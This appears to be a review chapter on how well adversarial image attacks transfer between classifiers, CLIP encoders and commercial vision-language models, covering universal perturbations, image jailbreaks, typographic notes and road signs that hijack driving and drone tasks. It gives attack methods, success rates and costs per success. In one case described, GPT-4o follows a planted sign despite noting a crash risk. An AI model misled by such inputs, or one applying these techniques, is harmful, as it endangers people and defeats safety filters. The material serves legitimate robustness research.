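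Many new attacks were no better than old ones. VMI-FGSM, a gradient-smoothing attack, averaged 52.7% across all the benchmark's models, and 10 of the 21 gradient attacks listed after it scored lower. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons that left out the strongest earlier attacks. Some researchers also compared transformation attacks with gradient attacks, which are generally weaker, instead of with other transformation attacks.

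The benchmark's results on transformers do not consistently support its conclusion that adjusting each surrogate's weight or regularising the gradients beats plain averaging. Plain averaging over four convolutional networks scored 54.4%. Of the four methods cited for the conclusion, one scored 55.3%, two scored slightly below plain averaging, and one scored 39.7%.

### Aiming for a chosen answer

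Attacks that need one particular label out of ImageNet's 1,000 transfer much less often than attacks that accept any wrong label. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) cites earlier results for the momentum attack, which succeeded up to 87.9% of the time on some models when any wrong label counted, but at most about 20% of the time when it needed a particular one.

The gap has narrowed, but only for some attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fell to 24.3% on the other convolutional networks and 23.2% on the transformers when it had to produce a chosen label. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, had the best targeted results, 82.8% and 73.7%, after 300 steps per image instead of the 10 used for untargeted attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues call the Everywhere Attack the state of the art for targeted transformations, but it averaged only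 60.5% and 49.1% on the same targets.

Plain averaging over four convolutional surrogates produced the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images for every transformer. Liu and colleagues succeeded far more often with large, varied ensembles, even at half the budget. In one comparison, their best method succeeded 58% to 79% of the time on three targets. They aimed for a few common categories such as "car" and "ship", which may be easier to imitate than the benchmark's labels.

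A little feedback from the target makes a transfer attack much more effective. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* combines transfer with queries. Its attack uses 20 surrogate models and adjusts the weight of each according to the target's response. Searching over 20 weights is much easier than searching over every pixel, and the attack produced successful targeted examples after an average of three queries. For an attacker who can query the target, this probably takes less effort than trying to make a transfer attack work without feedback.

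### Similar and dissimilar networks

Attacks usually transfer best between networks of similar design. The universal pattern for VGG-16 changed 73.1% of labels on VGG-19, its close relative, but only 56.5% on GoogLeNet. In the benchmark, the momentum attack prepared on ResNet-50 was about twice as effective on other convolutional networks as on transformers.

The difference in design matters less with stronger attacks. The success rate of OPS fell by only about four percentage points between the two groups. When the surrogate was a transformer instead, the best attack (LL2S) averaged 84.3% on four convolutional networks and 85.8% on three other transformers. Older convolutional networks also seem easy to attack whatever the surrogate, so their weakness may explain part of the apparent effect of similarity.

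Attacks don't necessarily transfer even between networks that share a design. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, prepared attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on another ResNet-50 hardened against attack. With ε = 4/255, none of the seven attacks caused errors on more than 2.2% of images. In the other direction, from the hardened network to the ordinary one, the most successful attack caused errors on 6.4%.

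### Smaller budgets and stricter counting

The usual budget of 16/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by about 6% of its full range, a change people can often see. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such a large change may spoil the image, so models could fail on it even if they share no particular weakness. They reran several leading attacks at a quarter of that budget, using only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. ResNet-50 was again the surrogate, and the targets were one modern convolutional network and two transformers.

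| OPS attack, average over three targets | ε = 16/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 11.7% | 0.3% |

OPS was the strongest of the seven attacks in all four conditions. At the smaller budget, it still fooled ResNet-50 itself at least 95% of the time but transferred less well to other classifiers. In the cost formula, cutting p from 71.9% to 14.3% makes each success five times as expensive.

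Even at 16/255, these rates are well below those in the benchmark. OPS caused errors on 67.2% of images on a Swin transformer here, compared with 96.3% in the benchmark, although both teams used the same software library and the same surrogate, ResNet-50. Excluding images that the models already misread explains some of the difference. Different versions of the networks may explain more, since Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that newer ResNet weights from a popular library are more robust than the old ones. A success rate for "ResNet-50 to Swin" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which versions the researchers used.

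### Estimating the risk from a few surrogates

A company that wants to know how exposed its own classifier is does not know which surrogate an attacker will choose, and testing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. With invented figures of 100 attacks, 64 surrogates, three budgets and 1,000 images, the company would have to make 19.2 million altered images. Even that would cover only single surrogates, although attackers can combine them.

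Cox and Bunzel consider complete testing infeasible because it is difficult to map everything a model shares with every possible surrogate. They also cite a proof that a related problem, training a simple classifier on data containing outliers, is computationally intractable in the worst case. Their first argument, about the size of the search, is better because the proof concerns tampering with training data and does not directly establish anything about transfer attacks.

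Their November 2025 proposal is to test a small, deliberately varied sample:

1. Measure the similarity between the company's model and a pool of candidate surrogates, using the CKA score described earlier.
2. Choose at least one surrogate above a high threshold and one below a low threshold, with more than two in total and preferably five or more.
3. Prepare attacks on each surrogate and record how often they fool the company's model.
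4. Fit a regression to these results and use it to estimate the risk.

Varying the surrogates is sensible, since five near-identical ones would probably reveal the same weaknesses. The suggested thresholds of 0.55 and 0.35 are harder to use. Among the 20 networks that Klause and Bunzel compared, CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only four or five of the 190 pairs would pass each threshold, and at least half of the networks would have no sufficiently similar surrogate.

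There is also little evidence that the regression in the last step would work, because CKA predicted transfer only weakly in Klause and Bunzel's own data. An average over surrogates could also be badly misleading, because an attacker can look for the best one. The highest rate in the sample is therefore more useful than the mean for estimating exposure. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues prepared OPS on ConvNeXt-B instead of ResNet-50, its success on the Swin transformer rose from 67.2% to 96.6%. A company that had tested only ResNet-50 would have greatly underestimated its exposure. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds a similar problem in benchmarks that leave out surrogates hardened against attack.

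### Many images, few independent targets

Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments were trained on ImageNet, so they share training images and a list of labels. Liu and colleagues derived a theoretical result for ensembles of models drawn independently from one population, but acknowledge that their own surrogates and targets do not meet this condition. A commercial classifier trained on private photographs with its own labels may share much less with a public surrogate. Such differences can matter a lot, as in the early split-data test on digits, where few attacks carried over to a network trained on other images.

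The benchmark also resizes every image before the attack, so the perturbation reaches the target at the size it was designed for, whereas a product may crop, resize or compress an upload first. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several studies did not save their altered images, and instead sent pixel values to the target with decimal places that an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving images as PNG or JPG files before testing.

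Testing many images can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand images tested on seven networks give 7,000 results, but only seven cases for judging whether the attack will work on an eighth network. Even if the seven were a random sample of the networks an attacker might face, success on all of them would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with failure on up to 35% of such networks. Success on a thousand independent networks would lower that figure to 0.3%. Related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, provide less information than independent ones.

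*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) studied composite images of objects on backgrounds, not pixel perturbations. The researchers used half of 40 classifiers to find the pairing of object and background that was hardest to classify, then tested it on the other half. The pairing lowered average accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on the composites used to choose it and by 6.6 points on composites made from new images. A study of transfer attacks could likewise choose the method and its settings on one group of models, then report how many models in another group the attack defeats.

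## Experiments on shared vision encoders and commercial AI models

The classifiers in the last section were complete models, each with a fixed list of labels. Many newer products are instead built on a ready-made vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other components to use. If several products contain the same encoder or close variants of it, an attacker could use a public copy to prepare an image that might work against all of them.

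### How CLIP learns and where developers reuse it

The best-known encoders of this kind come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. Both learn from huge numbers of pictures and captions collected from the web. The training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts the encoders so that each picture's embedding is closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. If s_jk is the similarity between picture j and caption k, the loss for picture j is

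−log( exp(s_jj/τ) / Σₖ exp(s_jk/τ) )

where τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The full loss also matches each caption against all the pictures.

These probabilities are sensitive to small changes in similarity. As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a monkey has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a monkey" and 0.25 with "a photo of a hen", and τ is 0.01. The formula then makes the monkey caption e⁵, or about 150, times as probable as the hen caption. An attacker who lowers the first similarity by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05 reverses those odds.

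CLIP can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a caption for each label, and the program picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Developers also build CLIP image encoders into vision-language models such as Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, which take images and text and answer in text. The language model in such a product gets information about a picture only through the encoder, so an attacker who can give a picture of a monkey an embedding typical of hens may not need to know anything about the language model.

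### One perturbation for many encoders and tasks

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that would disrupt many CLIP encoders and the models built on them. For a surrogate encoder f, they searched for a fixed pattern δ that minimises

similarity( f(x + δ), f(x) )

on average over many images x, with no pixel value changing by more than 12/255. Adding this pattern moves each image's embedding away from where it was, in no particular direction, so the attack is untargeted. A second version moves the embedding towards that of a sentence the attacker chooses.

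At each step, the program uses only a few encoders from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. It gives priority to encoders that the current pattern fools least and to those it has rarely tried. With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0 (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on nine CLIP encoders and four vision-language models, and kept all of the tested models' encoders out of the surrogate pool. They defined success as the relative fall in a task's usual score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success.

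| Task | Best earlier universal attack | One surrogate | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of eight datasets | 51.6% | 48.4% | 75.6% |
| Classification, ImageNet only | 40.4% | 31.2% | 63.4% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 43.8% | 42.3% | 71.8% |
| Writing captions, BLIP2 | 13.0% | 18.9% | 64.1% |
| Writing captions, LLaVA | 17.2% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Answering questions (OK-VQA), LLaVA | 11.7% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
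| Answering questions (VizWiz), MiniGPT-4 | 8.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

In the classification rows, the figure is close to the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies once the pattern is added. The captioning rows are harder to interpret because their score measures overlap with captions written by people, so a fall of 64.1% does not mean that BLIP2 described 64.1% of the pictures wrongly. The same pattern also had very uneven effects on the four vision-language models, and on one set of questions it barely affected MiniGPT-4.

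Most of the improvement came from using more surrogates rather than from how they were chosen. With the pool of 16, picking encoders at random gave an average classification result of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full method and 48.4% for a single surrogate. Expanding the pool from 16 to 32 encoders added 4.4 percentage points, and expanding it from 32 to 64 added only 2.0.

One of the older patterns in the comparison was made for ordinary image classifiers, but it averaged 50.8% on the CLIP encoders, nearly as much as the best earlier pattern made for CLIP. This suggests that CLIP encoders share some weaknesses with classifiers trained on labelled photographs.

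Huang and colleagues also published a collection of ready-made perturbations. Anyone who uses one has a fixed cost F close to zero, but defenders can download the same files to test their own products.

### One public model against classifiers and online services

UnivIntruder is a targeted attack that uses a single public CLIP model as its surrogate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker knows the target's labels but doesn't have its parameters or training images. The program uses a public set of other images to search for one pattern that makes any picture look like, say, a hen.

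The program calculates how the pattern shifts a picture's embedding, and compares this shift with the difference between the text embeddings of "hen" and of the picture's own label. The pattern improves as the shift aligns more closely with that difference and points less towards any other label. Using differences cancels out quirks of the public images, such as a bluish tint, because they are present both before and after the change. At every step, the program also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the pictures, as the transformation attacks in the last section do.

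The headline success rate of 85% on ImageNet is for MobileNet, the most vulnerable family of classifiers. The average over seven families was 69.7%, and Swin transformers gave the chosen label only 40.8% of the time. The attack also used a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the usual limit. In a small study with ten volunteers, changes of that size were mostly visible, although the volunteers called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. On the small CIFAR-10 images, cutting the budget to 16/255 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

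These are still high rates for a targeted attack with one surrogate, and access to CLIP alone does not explain them. When Xu and colleagues gave three earlier attacks the same CLIP model as a surrogate, the best averaged 28.2%. Their own attack's success rate on ResNet classifiers fell from 77.6% to 2.4% without its random transformations.

For online services, Xu and colleagues used the smaller budget of 16/255 and submitted 100 altered ImageNet photographs by hand, all with "hen" as the target. The image search engines returned hens, hen-like objects or things from a similar category for 84% of the photographs on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google. The rate for hens alone was above 40% on all four. For vision-language models, they counted an answer as a success if it named a hen, even if it also named what the picture really showed.

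| Model | Named only the hen | Named both | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 38% | 54% |

Only the results in the first column are useful to an attacker who wants to hide the real content of a picture, and GPT-4o did much better there than the other two models. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o named both objects but described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer, which Xu and colleagues counted as a detection. Four earlier attacks averaged between 7% and 13% across the seven services.

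Almost none of these experiments directly test the idea of a shared component. A ResNet or VGG classifier trained on ImageNet contains no CLIP encoder, and the companies do not say what their services contain. Xu and colleagues suggest that Baidu's system may resemble CLIP, but they are guessing from its high rate. The results fit better with the theory that networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features, whether or not they share components.

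### A large study that found almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough negative result. The researchers attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, many of which shared a vision encoder or a language model. Their images were meant to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests it would normally refuse. A program adjusted each image to raise the probability of a set of prewritten answers, and Claude 3 Opus rated the answers the models then produced.

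Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps. Images prepared on a single surrogate did not work on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder. Images prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others, even after much longer optimisation.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested four closely matched models, which had the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting values for the connecting layers. One was trained on a single dataset and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An image made for the first raised the average rating on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Images also partly transferred to later versions from the same training run, but became less effective as training went on. They did not transfer between two models that started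 out identical if the connecting layers were trained in a separate first stage in only one of them. The researchers did get images to transfer well to a particular target by preparing them on larger groups of models very similar to it.

They claim only that serious efforts to find transferable images of this kind mostly failed, not that such images are impossible. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rando and colleagues independently reached the same result in 2024.

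### Why the results probably do not conflict

Huang and colleagues wanted only to make a model's answers worse, and Xu and colleagues wanted a model to mention a hen. A single wrong object in the encoder's output is enough for either goal, but not for that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who wanted long, specific answers to many different requests.

The studies also developed their attacks against different parts of the system. X-Transfer and UnivIntruder change the embedding that an encoder produces, without involving a language model. If two products contain identical copies of an encoder, both copies will produce the same output for the altered image. Each product is trained to treat hen-like output as a hen, so the error should survive the different connecting layers. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images through the whole chain, including the connecting layers and the language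 model. Such an image can rely on details of how one language model reacts to unusual input, and these details differ even between models with the same encoder. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' account of attacks on internal representations, but Schaeffer is a co-author of that account, so it is not independent support.

These studies also define success differently. Huang and colleagues would count a 30% relative fall in a captioning score as moderate transfer, but an equally slight disturbance would probably not affect a rating of harmful answers.

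A difference in method may still explain some of the disagreement. UnivIntruder failed almost completely without random transformations, which shows that a missing step can make a workable attack look impossible. A cleaner comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same models, with the same budget and both goals. If attacks on the encoder reliably changed the descriptions but never produced the harmful answers, the difference in goals would explain most of the disagreement.

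The positive results are the more worrying ones for a company that builds on a public encoder, because an attacker can get past an image filter or mislead an image search just by making the system misdescribe a picture. The language model offers little protection against this.

### VISTA and the commercial models of 2026

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents an attack called VISTA and reports success rates of up to 93% on commercial models that the attacker had not queried beforehand. VISTA makes a separate perturbation for each image. The attacker supplies a target picture, and the altered image should lead the model to describe the target instead of what a person sees.

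Earlier attacks of this type use the surrogate encoders to look for the important regions of an image. VISTA instead uses the answers of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The program covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records how much the model's answers change. With 40 squares and three prompts, plus one query for the uncovered image, this takes 121 local queries. The program then runs 300 steps of the momentum attack described earlier to match the target picture's embeddings on eight public encoders, six of them CLIP or a close variant. The regions that affected the answers most get the largest share of the perturbation budget.

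The main test used 100 random pairs of source and target pictures, with a budget of 16/255. Each commercial model received the altered image and the prompt "Describe this image." It also described the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.3 counted as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran several earlier attacks on the same models for comparison.

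| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (one surrogate) | 4% | 1% | 3% | 1.00 |
| AnyAttack | 5% | 31% | 8% | not given |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% | 1.12 |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% | 3.19 |
| VISTA, no queries to the target | 93% | 81% | 64% | 6.35 |
| The same, stopping early | 92% | 80% | 63% | 3.28 |
| VISTA, 121 queries to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% | 9.10 |

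The headline figure of 93% is for GPT-5, where M-Attack did slightly better in about a sixth of the time. M-Attack is a much simpler method that matches random crops of the image to the target picture. With 100 pairs, the small differences on GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be chance. The difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large for that, with 95% confidence intervals of 54.2% to 72.7% for VISTA without queries and 13.3% to 28.9% for FOA-Attack, the next best method.

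The map of important regions seems to be responsible for the attack's advantage over FOA-Attack on Claude. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map from the version that queries the target, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, about the same as FOA-Attack's rate. On GPT-5, success fell only from 97% to 91%.

Models that reason at length before answering were somewhat harder to fool. VISTA without queries succeeded on 81% of images with OpenAI's o3, 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking. For Claude, the average similarity over all images was only 0.27. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged at most 0.45, so many of the descriptions counted as successes probably resembled the target only loosely.

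Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand through the companies' ordinary websites, which may change images in unknown ways before the model receives them. They reported 92% success overall, compared with an average of 79.3% in the main test. They selected the uploaded images from those VISTA had made, which may explain why the rate rose instead of falling.

### What each success costs

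The 6.35 minutes in the table cover only the optimisation. With the local queries to Qwen3-VL included, 100 images took about 15.15 GPU-hours, or 9.1 minutes each. This is a rough figure, since one variant with the same number of queries took 21.45 GPU-hours.

At an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour, a VISTA image would cost about $0.30 and an M-Attack image about $0.04. Dividing these costs by the success rates gives the cost per success, which is the m/p term of the cost formula. On GPT-5, this would be $0.33 for VISTA and $0.04 for M-Attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would be $0.47 for VISTA and $0.41 for M-Attack. Even on Claude, an attacker would therefore have little reason to prefer VISTA if any picture will do and failed attempts have no consequences. VISTA is worth the extra computing time if the attacker needs a particular picture to work, or if failed uploads put an account at risk.

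Almost all of the cost of a universal perturbation is fixed. At the same GPU price, the cheapest version of X-Transfer takes 0.3 GPU-days and costs about $14, as much as 48 VISTA images. However, the main X-Transfer results are for causing any error, not for producing a chosen description.

### How the threshold and the budget change the result

A similarity of 0.3 is a lenient standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report results under stricter standards for the version of VISTA that queries the target.

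| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

There is good evidence that the lenient threshold still detects real matches. The weakest attacks in the comparison scored between 0% and 5% on most models, so the judge rarely reports a false match. Three people who did not know the automatic ratings also checked 300 answers from the query-free version. They judged 77.7% to match the target, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4o, and agreed with it on 93.7% of the answers. Rewording the prompt changed the success rate by at most 3 percentage points. Two accurate descriptions of the same picture can also differ considerably, so a rating below 0.8 does not prove that an attack failed.

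The altered images do not reproduce the target in much detail. Each target picture had three keywords. On GPT-5, VISTA without queries produced at least one of them 88% of the time, but at least two only 35% of the time and all three only 19%. M-Attack imitated the target in more detail on GPT-5, producing at least two keywords 63% of the time, but VISTA is better at getting Claude to describe roughly what the target shows.

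The perturbation budget matters even more than the threshold. M-Attack does not query the target, so its results for each budget apply to pure transfer. VISTA's results for each budget again come from the version that uses queries.

| Attack and budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 4/255 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| M-Attack, 8/255 | 63% | 45% | 4% |
| M-Attack, 16/255 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
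| VISTA with queries, 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| VISTA with queries, 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| VISTA with queries, 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

VISTA had an advantage on Claude only at the largest perturbation budget. At 8/255 it succeeded on 5% of images, the same as FOA-Attack, even though it used 121 queries. If people check the images before the model processes them, the results at 16/255 may overstate the danger, because changes of that size can be visible. If no person checks the images, as with uploads to an automatic filter, the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small.

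Commercial models were not generally harder to fool than open ones. M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5 but averaged 54.8% across five open vision-language models. VISTA without queries averaged 69.4% on the same five, ranging from 53% on a small model from the Qwen2.5-VL series to 81% on LLaVA-1.5. Keeping a model's parameters secret did not by itself protect it from images prepared on other models.

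### One targeted pattern for closed models

VISTA has to be run again for every picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (January 2026) tested a single pattern meant to make any image look like a chosen target picture to a commercial model. They describe their work as the first systematic study of this setting, although UnivIntruder had already applied a universal targeted pattern to Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 in 2025. The main difference is that UnivIntruder defined its target by a label, while Lu and colleagues use an arbitrary image.

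Methods for single images adapt badly to this task. They usually compare a random crop of the source with a random crop of the target at each step, and a universal attack must also pick a random source image. These random choices make the gradient point in a different direction each time. Lu and colleagues average over several crops of the target, which reduces the variance of the gradient in proportion to the number of crops. They also give more weight to the parts of an image that can plausibly be made to resemble the target, since one fixed pattern cannot match every detail of every image.

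With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the attack's success rate on images not used to create it was higher than that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. These gains don't show how often the attack succeeded, so they are little guide to how dangerous the pattern is in absolute terms.

The reduction in fixed cost (F) may matter more to an attacker. A universal targeted pattern serves only one target, so the attacker incurs F again for each new description. Lu and colleagues first train a general starting pattern on many targets, then adapt it to each new one with fewer than 20 source images. After 50 steps, the adapted pattern did as well as or better than one built from scratch in 300 steps. Once the starting pattern exists, each new target needs about a sixth as many steps.

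*LAMP* (2026) extends universal perturbations to models that read several images at once. It derives the patterns from public pre-trained models for use against later models that the attacker has never seen. The design also accounts for an attacker who controls only some of the images in a conversation, which is more realistic than assuming control of all of them.

### Repeat tests by other researchers

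The comparison runs by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also partly replicate earlier work. M-Attack's developers had reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96% on the newer GPT-5, which is good evidence that the method works and that a new model version did not fix the problem. They also measured 67% on o3 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the original figure does not extend to every commercial model. The high figures are more trustworthy than the low ones, because researchers who rerun a competitor's attack have less reason than its developers to optimize it.

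Which products are easiest to fool can also change between versions. In the 2025 UnivIntruder tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the easiest of three vision-language models to fool. In the VISTA tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest of three, and the only one on which M-Attack and FOA-Attack mostly failed. The two studies used different attacks, targets and criteria, so the change may not be entirely due to the models. Almost all the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is vulnerable comes from VISTA, a new preprint whose main result on that model is based on 100 image pairs.

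## Experiments on attacks that use written words or image resizing

VISTA needs eight public encoders and several minutes of computing for every image. An attacker can avoid both requirements by putting a misleading word next to an object, or by hiding a second picture in an image so that it appears only when a product shrinks the image.

### Why a written label can outweigh the object

CLIP learns to match pictures from the web with their captions. If a photo shows a shop sign with the word "pizza" on it, the caption probably mentions pizza too, so a network that can read the sign will match the two more easily. Training rewards a correct match whether the network used the food or the letters. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested using this to attack it.

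In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that each respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. The rest of the network gets much the same signal from the symbol as from the object, so dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *multimodal neurons*, called these "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper.

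To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues had a program write the same text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as a success only if the model's label changed to the one they wanted.

| Text added | Label wanted | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
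| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are high for a targeted attack that uses one fixed pattern and no gradients. But they don't represent typical words, because the researchers had searched CLIP's neurons and the list of ImageNet labels for short texts that worked well.

Handwriting is useful mainly to an attacker without full access to CLIP, because an attacker with that access can do better by changing pixels. *Pixels still beat text*, which compared the two methods, found it generally very easy to switch CLIP's prediction from one CIFAR-10 class to another by following the gradient.

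### The same notes against 111 models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how widely typographic attacks transfer. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers copied each photograph and covered the writing in the copy with the colour of the note.

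Every model received the same photographs, which were not tuned for any particular model, and had to choose between the object and the word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across the 99 CLIP-type models. The researchers also tested 12 vision-language models, some of which appear below with two of the CLIP encoders.

| Model | Note blank | Word on note |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
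| CLIP ViT-L-14 (CommonPool data) | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's encoder chose the word over the object about two times in three. Both LLaVA models use that encoder, yet the larger one chose the object 85% of the time. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information about the object for a good language model to recover it. A better encoder may not be a simple remedy. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell.

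Training data also made a large difference. One encoder design scored 88.7% on the notes after training on an unfiltered collection of web images, but 71.2% when the developers had used OpenAI's CLIP to filter those images. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filtering passes on CLIP's weakness. If so, a model could pick up the weakness without using any of CLIP's parameters. Alternatively, the filtered images may teach a model to read better, which would also lower its score.

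The attack also carries over between digital and physical forms. The researchers used a computer to type the same words onto the blank notes. In an average CLIP-type model, the handwritten word worked on 359 photographs, and the typed word worked on 341 of those plus 154 others. Digital tests therefore somewhat overstate the danger of handwriting for these models. For the vision-language models, the two versions had similar success rates.

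A forced choice between two labels is artificial and may exaggerate the effect, because the attacker's word is always one of the options. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are also no longer new. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a different problem, harmful requests written as images, and found that success depended heavily on whether the text was legible.

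*Dyslexify* traces CLIP's handling of written words to certain attention heads in its later layers, which are units that move information between parts of the image. Switching these heads off improved performance on a typographic test by up to 22% without retraining. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) makes a similar change in the encoders of several vision-language models and reports that they answer questions about images with misleading text substantially better.

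### Signs that steer drones and vehicles

Robots often need to read, so developers cannot just switch that ability off. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from edited street scenes. In one, a model told to drive ahead turned right because of a billboard with the words "turn right". In the other, it drove past a "road closed" sign. Paying less attention to text would have helped in the first case but made the second worse.

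*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a sign can take over such a system. It tests two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, driving, and finding a police car from the air. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can query the model and knows its standing instructions.

The search for a sign has two stages. In the first, a language model suggests short phrases, a program puts them into a set of images, and the target model's answers guide the next suggestions. In the second, the program tries combinations of phrase and colour on all the images, keeps the best ones and generates similar candidates. This produces one sign meant to work from many viewpoints. The table shows how often the target model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used in the search.

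| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL made the attacker's preferred driving decision a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The paper's headline rate of 95.5% for the police-car task is higher than the 92.0% and 92.5% in its table for the images used in the search.

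Burbano and colleagues then tested printed signs with a small robot car while another vehicle blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign at the side. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with the sign at the side. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a crash but still treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

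The same GPT-4o lost less than three points of accuracy on the sticky notes. The signs had an advantage because they were found by searching against the target, but the tasks also differ in a way that probably matters more. A note that reads "taxi" is irrelevant to whether an object is a clock, and a capable model can ignore it. On a road or at a landing site, a written sign is often good evidence about what to do. The model has to determine who put the sign there and whether to trust it, and better image recognition does not solve that problem.

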